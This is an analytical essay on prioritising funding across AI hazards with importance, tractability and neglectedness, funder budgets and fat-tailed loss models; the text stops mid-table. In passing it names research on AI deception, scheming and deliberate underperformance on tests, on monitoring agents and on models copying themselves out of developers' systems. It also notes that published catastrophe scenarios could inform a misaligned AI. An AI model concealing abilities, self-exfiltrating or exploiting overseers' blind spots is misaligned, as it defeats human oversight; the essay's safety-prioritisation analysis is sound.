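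Informal scoring makes it easy to count neglectedness three times. A neglected problem may score high on neglectedness itself, on importance because nobody has reduced the harm, and on tractability because nobody has tried the obvious solutions.

Asking what doubling the effort on a problem would achieve removes much of the overlap, because doubling takes less money when a problem is neglected. Raters can also reduce the overlap by asking how bad a problem would be if nobody worked on it, or how easy it is compared with problems that get similar funding. They have to ask the same question about every problem on the list.

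People using the formula also have to keep the boundaries of the problem fixed. Someone who counts the harm from all epidemics but only the money spent on screening orders for synthetic DNA will make the problem look far more neglected than it is. Work that helps by accident is harder to account for. General medical research, for example, probably does more against ageing than the few institutes devoted to it. 80,000 Hours counts only deliberate effort and adjusts tractability to compensate. This can work because counting ten times as much money makes the problem look a tenth as neglected but also makes a 1% increase in funding ten times as large, so the two changes cancel.

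### Estimating the benefit directly

John Halstead, who worked on the method at the charity adviser Founders Pledge, doubts that the three steps are worth taking when a direct estimate is possible. Anyone who can estimate all three factors can already say what another $1 million would achieve. He cites, for example, an estimate that malaria nets save a child's life for about $7,500. Britain's National Health Service would spend that much to give a patient about four months of healthy life. The comparison favours the nets, and it doesn't require a figure for world spending on malaria or an assumption of diminishing returns.

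The same is true of some AI risks. The safeguards in the 2025 biosecurity survey would avert at least 850 expected deaths a year. If they cost a hypothetical $85 million a year, each death averted would cost at most $100,000, however much the world already spends on biosecurity.

80,000 Hours replies that direct estimates are often unavailable, for example in political campaigns, where circumstances keep shifting, and in original research, where nobody knows how long a discovery will take. People may have no idea what $1,000 would do for a young research field but still have a rough sense of its budget and of what twice as many researchers could achieve.

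The strength of this reply depends on whether people can judge the effect of doubling spending better than the effect of spending a fixed sum. Both judgements require some idea of the total cost of a solution, so the advantage may be small. Halstead accepts that ITN is useful when information is scarce, but objects to using it to settle high-stakes choices. People can still use the formula to narrow a long list of problems, then make direct estimates where they have the data.

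### Problems and solutions

Michael Dickens objects in *Evaluation frameworks* that ITN scores describe causes, whereas donors pay for particular interventions, such as deworming tablets or a campaign for an immigration bill. Dickens would compare the most promising interventions in each cause, starting from what they have achieved so far and adjusting for the strength of the evidence.

Data that Cotton-Barratt uses to make another point strengthen this argument. Among health interventions in poor countries, the most cost-effective group did about 10,000 times as much good per dollar as the least cost-effective group. With that much variation within one field, a good project in a low-ranked cause can easily do more good than a mediocre one in a high-ranked cause.

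Cause scores can help a funder decide where to look for projects. Coefficient Giving investigates a cause, hires a specialist to lead the work and commits to several years of grants before it knows most of the projects it will fund, so it can't compare those projects when choosing the cause. Someone choosing what to study for the next decade has a similar problem. For these decisions, a cause score is a forecast of whether good projects will turn up. It is of little use to a donor choosing between two actual proposals.

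Crowded problems can also have neglected solutions. Linda Linsefors gives the example of nuclear war in *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems*. Efforts to prevent it receive hundreds of millions of dollars a year, but very little of that goes to research on how to feed people if smoke blocks the sunlight afterwards. A funder who ruled out nuclear war as too crowded would never consider the food research.

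Splitting a problem into parts helps to find such gaps. If harm and spending divide in the same proportions, the ratio between them stays the same, as with 100 units of harm and $50 million spent versus 25 units and $12.5 million. If they divide unevenly, the split shows which parts get little money relative to their harm. But splitting too finely gives absurd results. One poor family that no charity has reached would count as infinitely neglected because nothing is spent on it, even if helping that family costs the same as helping any other. 80,000 Hours guards against this by assuming that every problem gets at least $1 million unless a thorough search shows otherwise.

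People can also easily misjudge which solutions lack money. Linsefors named rainforest protection as a neglected answer to climate change, and a commenter replied that natural solutions are among the best-funded parts of climate philanthropy. Other solutions get little money because they don't work well. Another commenter, who works in biotechnology, described a company that had almost no rivals making its kind of sensor but many in the wider market for tests. Its approach was rare because customers had plenty of alternatives.

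How strongly a small budget suggests an opportunity therefore depends on who else is giving. If all funders shared the same values and knew the returns, they would already have moved their money until the next dollar did equal good everywhere, and a cause would have a small budget only because little in it was worth funding. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact?* argues that neglectedness predicts marginal impact less well as other funders' values get closer to one's own. 80,000 Hours likewise says that neglect is a good sign only when others have bad reasons for it, such as giving too little weight to future generations. Before treating a small budget as an opportunity, a funder should be able to explain why others haven't funded the cause.

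## Applying the three factors to AI hazards

Funders and advisers who focus on AI risk use importance, tractability and neglectedness but seldom put numbers on them. 80,000 Hours, Coefficient Giving and Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, all say the three factors guide them, but none publishes scores for AI hazards. Outsiders have to infer these organizations' priorities from their lists, their budgets and the questions they ask about each grant.

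### Lists and budgets

80,000 Hours ranks problems by how much good one more person could do. *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* lists its top three as loss of control of advanced AI, the use of AI to concentrate power, and engineered pandemics, which it considers nearly tied. 80,000 Hours' main list includes persuasion only as one of the tools for seizing power and has no separate entry for cyberattacks, whereas the Delphi panel put weapons and cyberattacks among its top risks. Part of the difference probably comes from the weight 80,000 Hours gives to outcomes that could end humanity or permanently determine its future.

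80,000 Hours used to publish scores, and in 2016 it rated ten areas on its points scale. Risks from AI came out over a thousand times more promising than health in poor countries, according to Effective Altruism Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations*. It later dropped the scores because the rough calculations hadn't really been driving the organisation's views and the results looked more precise than they were, its website director explained in a reply to *Should 80,000 Hours be more transparent about how they rank*. Instead, the director surveyed staff and outside advisers, started from the previous list and settled the order by judgement.

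80,000 Hours' *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025) merged separate categories into a more unified ranking. 80,000 Hours says it is "pretty sure" that some of the order is wrong. It adds that someone who gave no weight to future generations or animals, but expected transformative AI by 2030, would plausibly still put AI and biological risks first, while someone who rejected all of the list's main assumptions might put global health first.

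Coefficient Giving's budgets give more detail than its criteria do. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports these commitments:

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety, security and building the field | $168 million | $351 million | over $1 billion expected |
| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | over $150 million so far |

AI has received roughly five to seven times as much funding as biosecurity throughout, while both budgets have grown at least fivefold. That ratio does not amount to a ranking of the two risks, because a single grant can change it substantially. One AI grant of $160 million, for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, is about as large as the whole biosecurity figure for 2026. Grants like that depend on finding a team that can spend the money well, and Coefficient Giving says staff time is the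 main limit on its own growth.

Longview Philanthropy's *Grantmaking* describes a similar approach, in which staff use the three factors to choose fields and then investigate individual grants. They ask what would happen without the money, why the grant might fail and what harm it might do. They recommend a grant only if at least two of them think it exceptional.

Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund* paid out $11.1 million to 18 organisations in its first nine months, up to September 2025. Longview is now closing a smaller public fund that covered AI, engineered pathogens and nuclear weapons. Longview Philanthropy's *Emerging Challenges Fund* attributes the closure to the staff time such a fund needs, so the decision is weak evidence of how Longview ranks the three dangers.

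### Scores for research areas

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, has published numerical scores for areas of research rather than hazards. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of technical work on AI reliability and security for *Expert Survey* (2025). Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 of them rated at least one area. The team asked people to rate only areas they knew.

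For each area, respondents gave their agreement with two statements on a scale from 1 to 5. The statement for importance was that solving the area's core problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic impact. For tractability, it was that another $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. The team multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score out of 25. These are the top five areas, one from the middle and the bottom one:

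| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise | Raters per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 | 3–4 |
| Tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 | 3 |
| Tests for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 | 4 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 | 9 |
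| Tests for cyber capabilities | 4.50 | 4.25 | 19.13 | 4 |
| Preventing a model from copying itself out of its developer's systems | 4.00 | 2.75 | 11.00 | 4 |
| Analysing how training searches for good solutions | 2.00 | 2.33 | 4.67 | 3 |

Most of these scores come from very few raters. If one of the three people who rated the importance of the weapons tests had scored it one point lower, the tests' promise score would have fallen to 18.78 and their rank from second to fifth. O'Brien and colleagues left out 29 areas because two or fewer people had rated them. They also say that their top 15 areas all averaged at least 4 on both questions, but two of the 15 averaged 3.86 and 3.50 on tractability.

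The survey's scores can't be used to rank the hazards themselves. Tests for weapons, persuasion and cyber capabilities score within about one point of each other, while two kinds of work on autonomy (monitoring agents and preventing self-copying) score almost nine points apart. Tests for automated AI research, which is also part of autonomy, are among the 29 areas without a score.

A disaster that kills 150 people and an epidemic that kills a million get the same answer to the importance question, because both exceed its threshold. The top band of a risk matrix also groups them together.

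Neglectedness has no separate question, but the question about what a fixed $10 million would achieve partly covers it. Multiplying the promise score by a neglectedness score would therefore count neglect twice.

The fixed sum also puts expensive work at a disadvantage. Access control for AI systems scored 4.75 for importance but only 2.75 for tractability, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest programmes of more than $10 million over two to five years for security work of this kind. A low score on the survey's tractability question is a weak reason for a funder that now makes grants of $160 million not to fund such work.

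The result for detecting hidden abilities, including those a model conceals by deliberately underperforming on tests, is more reliable. Sixteen people rated this area, more than any other, and they largely agreed on a score of 18.59. However, the team recruited many respondents because they had published on the listed subjects, so these respondents may have been too hopeful about what their own fields could achieve.

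### Four hazards in one table

For each hazard, the table below shows the average harm averted per extra dollar if annual spending doubled. This is the hazard's annual harm multiplied by the share that doubling would remove, then divided by current annual spending. Asterisks mark illustrative inputs, and each death counts as an illustrative $10 million.

| Hazard | Annual harm | Share removed by doubling effort | Annual spending | Harm averted per extra dollar |
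|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | $1bn–$8,000bn | 1–10% | $1bn–$10bn | $0.001–$800 |
| Cyber offence | $8bn–$270bn | 1–10% | $0.5bn*–$200bn* | $0.0004–$54 |
| Persuasion | $1bn*–$100bn* | 1–10% | $0.05bn*–$1bn* | $0.01–$200 |
| Loss of control | $1bn*–$32,000bn | 1–10% | $1bn–$3bn* | $0.003–$3,200 |

The low figure for biology assumes that AI adds 0.1 percentage points to the annual chance of an epidemic with 100,000 deaths, as in the 2025 forecasting survey's scenario with strong safeguards. The high figure uses the upper estimate in 80,000 Hours' *Preventing catastrophic pandemics*, a 1 in 100 chance that a biological catastrophe causes extinction within a century. That is about 800,000 expected deaths a year, including deaths from catastrophes that don't involve AI.

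The cyber range comes from the cost estimates for Mythos Preview. Its low end is for filtered public access with the smallest baseline, and its high end is for open weights with the largest. The high figure for loss of control, 3.2 million expected deaths a year, comes from spreading the forecasting tournament's 3% chance of extinction this century over 75 years.

80,000 Hours estimates that $1–2 billion a year is spent on preventing engineered pandemics, and says that spending on worst-case pandemics of all kinds is probably under $10 billion. Its estimate for AI alignment and control is about $1 billion. That figure is probably out of date, since Coefficient Giving alone expects to commit more than that across its AI work in 2026.

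Tractability has the same range in every row because there is little evidence to separate the hazards. *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* suggests 1% for a problem where progress is slow and 10% or more for an easy one. The Delphi panel estimated nearly the same proportional falls from mitigation for the categories that cover these hazards, so its estimates don't help much either.

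Every range in the last column includes $0.01 to $54, so the four hazards could rank in any of the 24 possible orders. Persuasion can reach $200, well above the cyber maximum, but only because of invented figures. A hazard can easily look neglected when nobody has counted the spending on it.

Comparing two hazards under the same assumptions tells a funder more. Take an AI contribution to biological risk of 12,000 expected deaths a year (1.2 percentage points, with a million deaths per epidemic) and spending of $2 billion. For cyberattacks, take the central estimate of $68 billion in added harm and an illustrative $1 billion of spending on AI-related defence. If the two are equally tractable, only harm divided by spending matters:

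| Value of preventing a death | Biology | Cyber | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 (implied by the Delphi scale) | 0.6 | 68 | cyber, by 113 times |
| $10 million | 60 | 68 | cyber, narrowly |
| $20 million (implied by state laws) | 120 | 68 | biology, by 1.8 times |

Better evidence about AI wouldn't settle this comparison if the disagreement is about how to value a life.

The value of a life doesn't affect the choice between biology and loss of control, because deaths dominate both estimates. The ranking does depend on the chance of extinction. If biology has a 1% chance of causing extinction within a century and gets $2 billion a year, and loss of control gets $1 billion, loss of control ranks first when its chance of causing extinction this century is above about 0.4%. The tournament's 3% is well above that, but a sceptic who thinks the chance is 0.1% would rank biology first.

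### Where the problem begins and ends

The $1 billion for cyber defence covers only AI-related work. Companies and governments spend far more on security in general, and much of that spending also stops attackers who use AI. The total for biology also depends on what is counted. According to 80,000 Hours, one estimate put worldwide spending on preventing and mitigating disease outbreaks at about $130 billion, but only a small part of that goes to work on the most catastrophic pandemics.

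With deaths valued at $10 million and the harm figures unchanged, the choice of boundary decides the ranking:

| | AI-related cyber defence only ($1bn*) | All cybersecurity ($200bn*) |
|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemics only ($2bn) | cyber ahead by 1.1 times | biology ahead by 176 times |
| All outbreak spending ($130bn) | cyber ahead by 74 times | biology ahead by 2.7 times |

An analyst who wanted a particular winner could get it by drawing one boundary tightly and the other loosely.

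Using the same scope for harm and spending narrows the gap only slightly. Dividing all $500 billion of cybercrime harm by all $200 billion of security spending gives a ratio of 2.5 rather than 0.34, still far below the ratio of 68 for AI-related work alone. A lower tractability estimate has to account for the rest of the gap. If ordinary security work already blocks most AI-enabled attacks, doubling the $1 billion of specialised work will achieve less than its small budget suggests.

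A direct estimate for a single project avoids the boundary problem. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who runs Coefficient Giving's biosecurity fund, discussed stockpiling protective breathing equipment. If the price fell to $10 and each item lasted 20 years, protection would cost 50 cents per person per year. For about 340 million Americans that is $170 million a year. At $10 million per death, the stockpile would be worth buying if it averted an average of 17 deaths a year. (Storage and distribution would add to the cost.)

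This example also shows why biology might be more tractable than its place in the table suggests. Coefficient Giving's *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness* lists funded work on masks, pathogen detection and ultraviolet light that disinfects shared rooms. These measures protect against many pathogens, so nobody needs to predict which one an attacker would choose.

*Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* says that cybersecurity is a crowded field but that security for AI developers still has important gaps, mainly because funders don't receive promising applications. If so, the shortage is of people who can start projects, and a formula that measures neglectedness in dollars will overstate how much an additional dollar can achieve.

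### Work that AI may do later

A problem that gets little attention today may get much more later, from AI systems as well as people. *Neglectedness should account for AI labour* argues that the neglectedness score should include all the effort a problem would receive anyway, including future work by AI. It gives the example of infinite ethics, a branch of philosophy that few people work on now but that AI may later solve.

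With logarithmic returns, the adjustment can be large. Suppose people will put $1 billion of work into a problem, and AI systems will later add the equivalent of $99 billion. Total effort is then 100 times the human effort alone, so an extra dollar is worth a hundredth of what it would be without the AI work.

That assumes the AI labour arrives in time. If there is only a 50% chance that it does, the extra dollar keeps 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.01, or about half its original value. A funder would have to be about 91% sure that AI would do the work in time before cutting the estimate to a tenth. Since the timing is uncertain, it seems reasonable to cut most estimates by a factor of two or so, and to make much larger cuts only for problems that can obviously wait.

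*Neglectedness should account for AI labour* gives four reasons why a problem might not wait:

- It has a deadline, like tests that developers must finish before they release a model.
- People need the solution before they can safely use the AI labour at all.
- AI is bad at the work, or people don't trust it to do the work.
- Nobody will assign AI to it, perhaps because the subject is taboo or conflicts with a developer's interests.

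These reasons affect the four hazards differently. AI can find and fix software flaws, and companies will pay for this work, so future AI labour probably lowers the value of some cyber defence work today. It lowers the value of a mask stockpile much less, because manufacturing and delivery take time. The case for early work is strongest for loss of control, because people who waited would be relying on AI systems they couldn't yet control to solve the problem of controlling them. The last reason could apply to research on persuasion if developers profit from persuasive products.

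If Anthropic and OpenAI go public, philanthropists could have roughly $40 billion more to give each year, according to an estimate that Coefficient Giving's chief executive discussed in Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. If even a small share of that went to AI safety, the field would be far less neglected.

Coefficient Giving nevertheless treats the expected money as a reason to spend faster now. New organisations need time to hire and plan, so it argues that funding them today will let later donors use their money well. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* makes a similar case for early grants, though it expects most of them to achieve little or nothing. The argument is good where the main obstacle is a lack of capable organisations, but weaker for a project that an existing team could carry out just as well two years from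 now.

### Work that may make things worse

The formula assumes that more effort reduces harm, but some safety work could increase it. For example, the top area in O'Brien and colleagues' survey was forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow. One respondent worried that this research would also help people build more capable AI with dangerous uses, which could cancel out the safety benefit. Tools that find software flaws have a similar problem because attackers can use them too.

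Suppose a project has a 2% chance of lowering the risk of human extinction by 0.01 percentage points and a 1% chance of raising it by the same amount. A change of 0.01 points corresponds to 800,000 expected deaths among 8 billion people. The expected benefit is 0.02 × 800,000 − 0.01 × 800,000, or 8,000 deaths averted. If the chance of backfiring is 3% instead, the project causes 8,000 expected deaths. Unlike an error about the size of the effect, which changes only the size of the total, an error about its direction can mean the project is worse than doing nothing.

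Risk aversion can also make a project's estimated value negative. The research organisation Rethink Priorities has a model that compares the cost-effectiveness of different causes and includes the chance that a project backfires. For a generic large project on AI misalignment, with placeholder inputs, nearly all of the model's estimates under risk-averse weightings are negative. In the example above, a funder who weights deaths the project causes three times as heavily as deaths it averts would get 16,000 − 24,000 = −8,000.

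People disagree about whether to be risk-averse in this way. The extra weight applies to harm that the project itself causes. Someone who only wants to minimize the chance of human extinction should still fund the project in the example, because on balance it lowers that chance. Longview Philanthropy calls itself risk-neutral, and Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* argues that philanthropists can take bigger risks than investors because they face nothing quite like bankruptcy. This argument addresses the worry about wasting money better than the worry about backfiring, since other people bear the harm if a project makes a catastrophe more likely.

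Funders can respond by examining the downside of each grant separately. Longview Philanthropy gives donors the best case against every grant it recommends and makes predictions that it can check later. Funders can also pay for research into whether a type of work helps or harms, or prefer projects that are hard to misuse, such as mask stockpiles, which may waste money but are unlikely to cause an epidemic.

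### The case for spreading money

If a funder can't tell which hazard should come first, it can divide its money among several. Suppose one funder pays for all the work on two hazards, and thinks there is a 60% chance that only the first is serious and a 40% chance that only the second is. With logarithmic returns and equal tractability, it should choose the share *x* for the first hazard that maximises

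0.6 × ln *x* + 0.4 × ln(1 − *x*)

The best value is *x* = 0.6, so each hazard should get a share of the money equal to its probability. Giving everything to the likelier hazard would leave the other unfunded in the 40% of cases where it is the one that matters.

The answer is different for a donor with $1 million when each hazard already receives $1 billion. Such a small gift hardly changes the returns, so the donor would do more good in expectation by giving all of it to the first hazard. Coefficient Giving agrees that smaller donors may sensibly concentrate on a single area.

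Coefficient Giving also spreads its money because it is unsure how to compare, for example, helping animals with protecting future generations, and it doubts that any neutral standard could settle the matter. This reason matters less when choosing among AI hazards, since epidemics and cyberattacks are bad on most moral views. Its more practical reasons apply better. A funder with staff in several areas can move money quickly when the evidence changes, and can apply in one area what it has learned in another. 80,000 Hours makes a similar point about careers, that someone who explores a new problem can show others whether it is worth working on.

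*A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* objects to splitting money between worldviews without comparing the results. It recommends estimating the value of projects in different areas and moving money until the last dollar does equal good in each area, in every year. This aim is right in principle, but it requires much narrower estimates than those in the four-hazard table. A funder can move towards it by comparing the weakest project it funded in each area with the best one it rejected elsewhere. If the best rejected project on cyber defence was clearly better than the weakest grant on loss of control, some of the money should move to cyber defence.

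## When rare extremes dominate the estimate

A funder who wants the last dollar spent on each hazard to do equal good needs to know the average harm from each one. For some hazards, most of that average comes from events so rare that nobody has seen one. Statisticians call losses fat-tailed when rare extremes account for much of the average. Epidemic deaths are an example, since one epidemic can account for more than a third of the deaths in a list of 72 epidemics. Human height is not fat-tailed, because the tallest person in a town of 10,000 barely affects the town's average.

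### The Pareto distribution

The best-known model of a fat tail is the Pareto distribution. It has a minimum loss, m, and an exponent, a, and the probability that a loss exceeds some larger amount x is

P(X > x) = (m/x)ᵃ

The exponent controls how quickly large events become rare. At an exponent of 1.5, an event ten times larger is about 32 times rarer (10¹·⁵), while at 1.1 it is only about 13 times rarer. If a is above 1, the mean is a/(a − 1) times the minimum loss:

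| Exponent | Median (× minimum) | Mean (× minimum) | Share of the mean from the worst 1% of events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 2 | 10% |
| 1.5 | 1.6 | 3 | 22% |
| 1.1 | 1.9 | 11 | 66% |
| 1 or below | 2 or more | infinite | – |

When the exponent falls from 1.5 to 1.1, the size of a typical event changes little, but the mean almost quadruples. At an exponent of 1, an event ten times larger is ten times rarer, so each tenfold range of sizes adds the same amount to the mean. There is no largest range, so the mean grows without limit. Below 1, each range adds more than the one before.

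A short record gives a poor estimate of such a mean. Fifty events have a 60% chance (0.99⁵⁰) of including none of the worst 1%, so their average will usually be too low. Fitting the exponent and calculating the mean from it doesn't help much, because 50 events determine an exponent near 1.5 only to within about 0.4, so the mean could be anywhere from 2 to 13 times the minimum.

The UK register's top grade, 5, covers any event that kills more than 1,000 people. If deaths in those events follow a Pareto distribution, the average event kills 3,000 people at an exponent of 1.5 and 11,000 at 1.1. The grade is the same in both cases, so it doesn't show differences within the part of the range that contributes most to expected deaths.

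Planners deliberately leave that part out of a reasonable worst-case scenario, which excludes highly unlikely variants. Excluding the worst 1% of events removes 22% of expected deaths when the exponent is 1.5 and 66% when it is 1.1. This is sensible for deciding how many hospital beds to keep ready, because no country can prepare fully for every conceivable disaster, but it is a bad basis for comparing hazards because it removes a far larger share of expected deaths from some than from others.

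### Epidemics

The best-known evidence on epidemics is Cirillo and Taleb's *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020), which covers 72 epidemics that each killed more than 1,000 people, from the plague of Athens in 429 BC to Covid-19. The median death toll was 76,000 and the mean was 4.9 million. The Black Death alone accounts for about 39% of the deaths. If the underlying distribution had a finite mean, the largest epidemic's share of total deaths should shrink towards zero as the record gets longer, but Cirillo and Taleb saw no sign of this.

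For the epidemics that killed more than about 200,000 people, they estimated an exponent of about 0.6, which would make the mean infinite. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval of very roughly 0.4 to 1.7, so a finite mean is still possible. The best estimate stayed below 1 when they randomly changed every death toll by up to 20%, and when they dropped up to seven epidemics at a time. (They counted only 133,500 deaths from Covid-19, because they were writing in April 2020. Official counts later passed 7 million.)

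An epidemic can't kill more people than are alive, so the true mean must be finite. Cirillo and Taleb set a ceiling at the world's population and calculated a "shadow mean", which includes possible epidemics larger than any on record. For epidemics above their threshold, the shadow mean was 20.1 million deaths, compared with a simple average of 13.9 million.

Álvaro Corral disputes that the mean is infinite. In *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* (Corral, 2020), he fitted a lognormal distribution, which always has a finite mean, to the same 72 epidemics. Data simulated from this distribution showed the same patterns that Cirillo and Taleb had taken as signs of an infinite mean. A power law, the type of curve that includes the Pareto, was a credible alternative to the lognormal only for the 21 largest epidemics.

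Corral's objection seems right, but it makes less practical difference than one might expect, because rare extremes dominate the estimate under either model. With a ceiling of 8 billion deaths, his curve has a mean of about 14 million, nearly three times the average of the recorded epidemics. The worst 1% of epidemics account for about four-fifths of that mean.

The exponent matters a great deal for the earlier estimates of biological risk. Take the forecasters' 0.3% annual chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths, and suppose that the toll follows a Pareto distribution with a ceiling of 8 billion. For any exponent other than 1, the average toll is

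m × [1 + (h¹⁻ᵃ − 1)/(1 − a)]

where h is the ceiling divided by the minimum, here 80,000. Expected deaths come to about 900 a year at an exponent of 1.5, 2,300 at 1.1 and 68,000 at 0.6. The last figure is more than twice what the same annual chance gave with a fixed toll of 10 million.

I would be a mistake to treat 68,000 as a finding.

About 40% of the estimate comes from the 1 in 875 epidemics that, on this curve, would kill everyone, and no historical record could confirm that part of the curve. Many of the 72 epidemics happened before antibiotics and vaccines, and an engineered pathogen might behave quite differently from a natural one.

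### Cyberattacks

Large cyber losses look fat-tailed too. *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (Henderson, Solomko and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to search insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 and found more than 150 events that each hit at least two organisations. It measured size by the number of victims because claims don't show the full economic loss. The results imply a Pareto exponent of 0.74, so an event ten times larger is only about 5.5 times rarer and adds about 1.8 times as much to the expected loss.

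The largest event in Henderson and colleagues' data was the MOVEit breach, to which they assign a loss of about $2 billion. They expect an event 100 times larger about once every 206 years, but the standard deviation is 621 years, so the estimate is little more than a guess. They find this result reassuring because five natural disasters have each cost over $100 billion in the past 20 years and insurers survived them. They add that victims can limit the damage by reacting, as companies did when they switched off their computers during the NotPetya attack.

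The exponent is uncertain, and a lognormal distribution fits the claims about as well as a power law. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, cite two studies that estimate the exponent for cyber losses at between 0.6 and 0.7, whereas *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (2022) reports a finite mean. Loss data are also scarce. Malavasi, Peters and colleagues (2021), in *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability*, started with more than 132,000 recorded cyber events, but only 3,792 had both a loss figure and the company details they needed.

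Nobody has a comparable record for AI persuasion or loss of control, so anyone who ranks all four hazards by expected harm has to assume how fat the tails are for those two.

### The dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman argued that ignorance can itself create a fat tail. His example in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) was global warming, but the argument applies to any catastrophe with few precedents.

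Suppose damage follows a normal distribution, the bell curve. If analysts know its standard deviation, a result five standard deviations above the average has a chance of about 1 in 3.5 million. If they have to estimate the standard deviation from nine observations, they must allow for the possibility that the true one is larger, so the chance of a result five *estimated* standard deviations above the average is about 1 in 2,700.

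Weitzman combined this with a common assumption in economics, that the harm from losing a unit of consumption grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. Under these conditions, the expected benefit of saving one more unit of consumption for the future is infinite, so ordinary cost-benefit analysis breaks down. This result is called the dismal theorem. Weitzman restored a finite answer by putting a value on the survival of civilisation, much as governments put a value on preventing a death. But the answer depends heavily on that value, which he presumed to be very large.

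William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the theorem needs two strong conditions. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010), he sets them out in a simplified model. Welfare at consumption c is proportional to −c¹⁻ᵅ, where α is above 1 and measures aversion to risk. The probability density of very low consumption is proportional to cᵏ, so a smaller k means a fatter tail. Expected welfare is finite only if

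k + 2 − α > 0

With α = 2.5 and k = 1.5, the left side is 1, so expected welfare is finite. With α = 3.5 and k = 1, it is −0.5, so expected welfare is minus infinity. A fat tail therefore makes expected welfare minus infinity only if it is fat enough relative to people's aversion to risk.

Nordhaus thinks neither condition holds for climate change. He thinks near-zero consumption is extremely bad but not infinitely bad, since societies would not spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid with a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of hitting the Earth. He also looked at past economic disasters and found their tail was not fat enough. Weitzman thought past experience can't rule out a fat tail, because the worst outcomes lie outside that experience, and that anyone who leaves the tail out of an analysis should have to explain why. He later wrote that he was more committed to these basic ideas than to the details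 of his approach (Weitzman 2011).

Weitzman seems right that analysts who leave out rare extremes should have to justify doing so. Nordhaus also seems right that expected harm is not infinite, since in a ranking by deaths it can't exceed the world's population. The choice of limit still affects the estimate, and people who count the loss of future generations will set it far above 8 billion.

Nordhaus also points out that a hazard's tail can dominate its expected harm without affecting the choice between policies. If nothing could stop the very largest asteroids, they would add a great deal to the expected harm from asteroids but nothing to the value of a programme that deflects smaller ones.

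### The chance that the analysis is wrong

Analysts sometimes conclude that a catastrophe has a tiny probability, such as one in a billion. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg argued in *Probing the Improbable*, which discusses fears about the Large Hadron Collider, that such a figure is usually much less certain than it looks. It is the probability of disaster if the analysis is sound. The overall probability also has to include the chance that the analysis contains a mistake:

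P(disaster) = P(sound) × P(disaster if sound) + P(flawed) × P(disaster if flawed)

Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the analysis is flawed, and that the disaster would then have a 1 in 10,000 chance. The total is

0.999 × 0.000000001 + 0.001 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0000001

or about 1 in 10 million, which is 100 times the original estimate. Refining the calculation from one in a billion to one in a trillion would hardly change the total. An independent check that made a flaw ten times less likely would cut it almost tenfold.

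The same adjustment shrinks the gaps between unlikely hazards. If analyses put one hazard at one in a billion and another at one in a million, the second looks 1,000 times as likely. With the same allowance for error in both, it is only about 11 times as likely.

The argument matters most for claims that a model is almost certainly safe, particularly when someone calculated the risk by multiplying many small probabilities. It makes little difference to larger estimates. Adding 1 in 10 million to a forecast of 0.3% a year hardly changes it, although the forecast may be wrong for other reasons. The argument also doesn't show that the true probability is high. Somebody still has to estimate the chance of disaster if the analysis is flawed, and that chance could be tiny too.

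### Scenario writers and underwriters

An analysis can also miss a disaster because nobody thought of it. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose a routine for finding such gaps. One group writes detailed stories of AI catastrophes. A separate group of insurance underwriters estimates the probability of each story and the loss it would cause. An agency then adds the results to its estimate of total risk, publishes the update and commissions another story.

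The model for this is an exercise under the US Terrorism Risk Insurance Program. Officials give insurers a precise description of a hypothetical attack, including its place and time, and ask what it would cost them. Jackson and colleagues describe most existing work on catastrophic AI risk as qualitative, with few ways to assign probabilities to scenarios, and underwriters could help fill that gap.

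Carpenter and colleagues calculate how much expected loss an analyst leaves out by skipping the exercise. Suppose an unprecedented kind of disaster has a 2% chance each year and an average loss of $50 billion, so its expected loss is $1 billion a year. An analyst with a 30% chance of thinking of it unaided will, on average, leave out $700 million of that.

Keeping the writers separate from the underwriters should also restrain alarm, because writers have a reason to make a story dramatic, but underwriters can reply that it is nearly impossible. Carpenter and colleagues warn regulators not to impose the strictest rules just because someone has imagined the end of the world.

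The proposal is promising for finding missing hazards but less convincing for measuring them. Underwriters have no past AI catastrophes to learn from, so their probabilities may be no better than the Delphi panel's. The mathematical model assumes that average losses are finite and that the decision-maker is risk-neutral, so it does not address the hardest problems with fat tails. Adding up overlapping stories would count some harm twice. Publishing the stories might also give attackers ideas, or show a misaligned AI system which dangers its overseers had not considered.

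### Rules that take the tail into account

Decision-makers can respond to fat tails in several ways, and the choice can change the ranking. In an invented example, hazard A has a 10% chance each year of killing more than 1,000 people and a tail exponent of 1.5. Hazard B has a 1% chance each year of killing that many, but its tail exponent is 0.7.

| Deaths | Annual chance of exceeding this, hazard A | Annual chance of exceeding this, hazard B |
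|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 1% |
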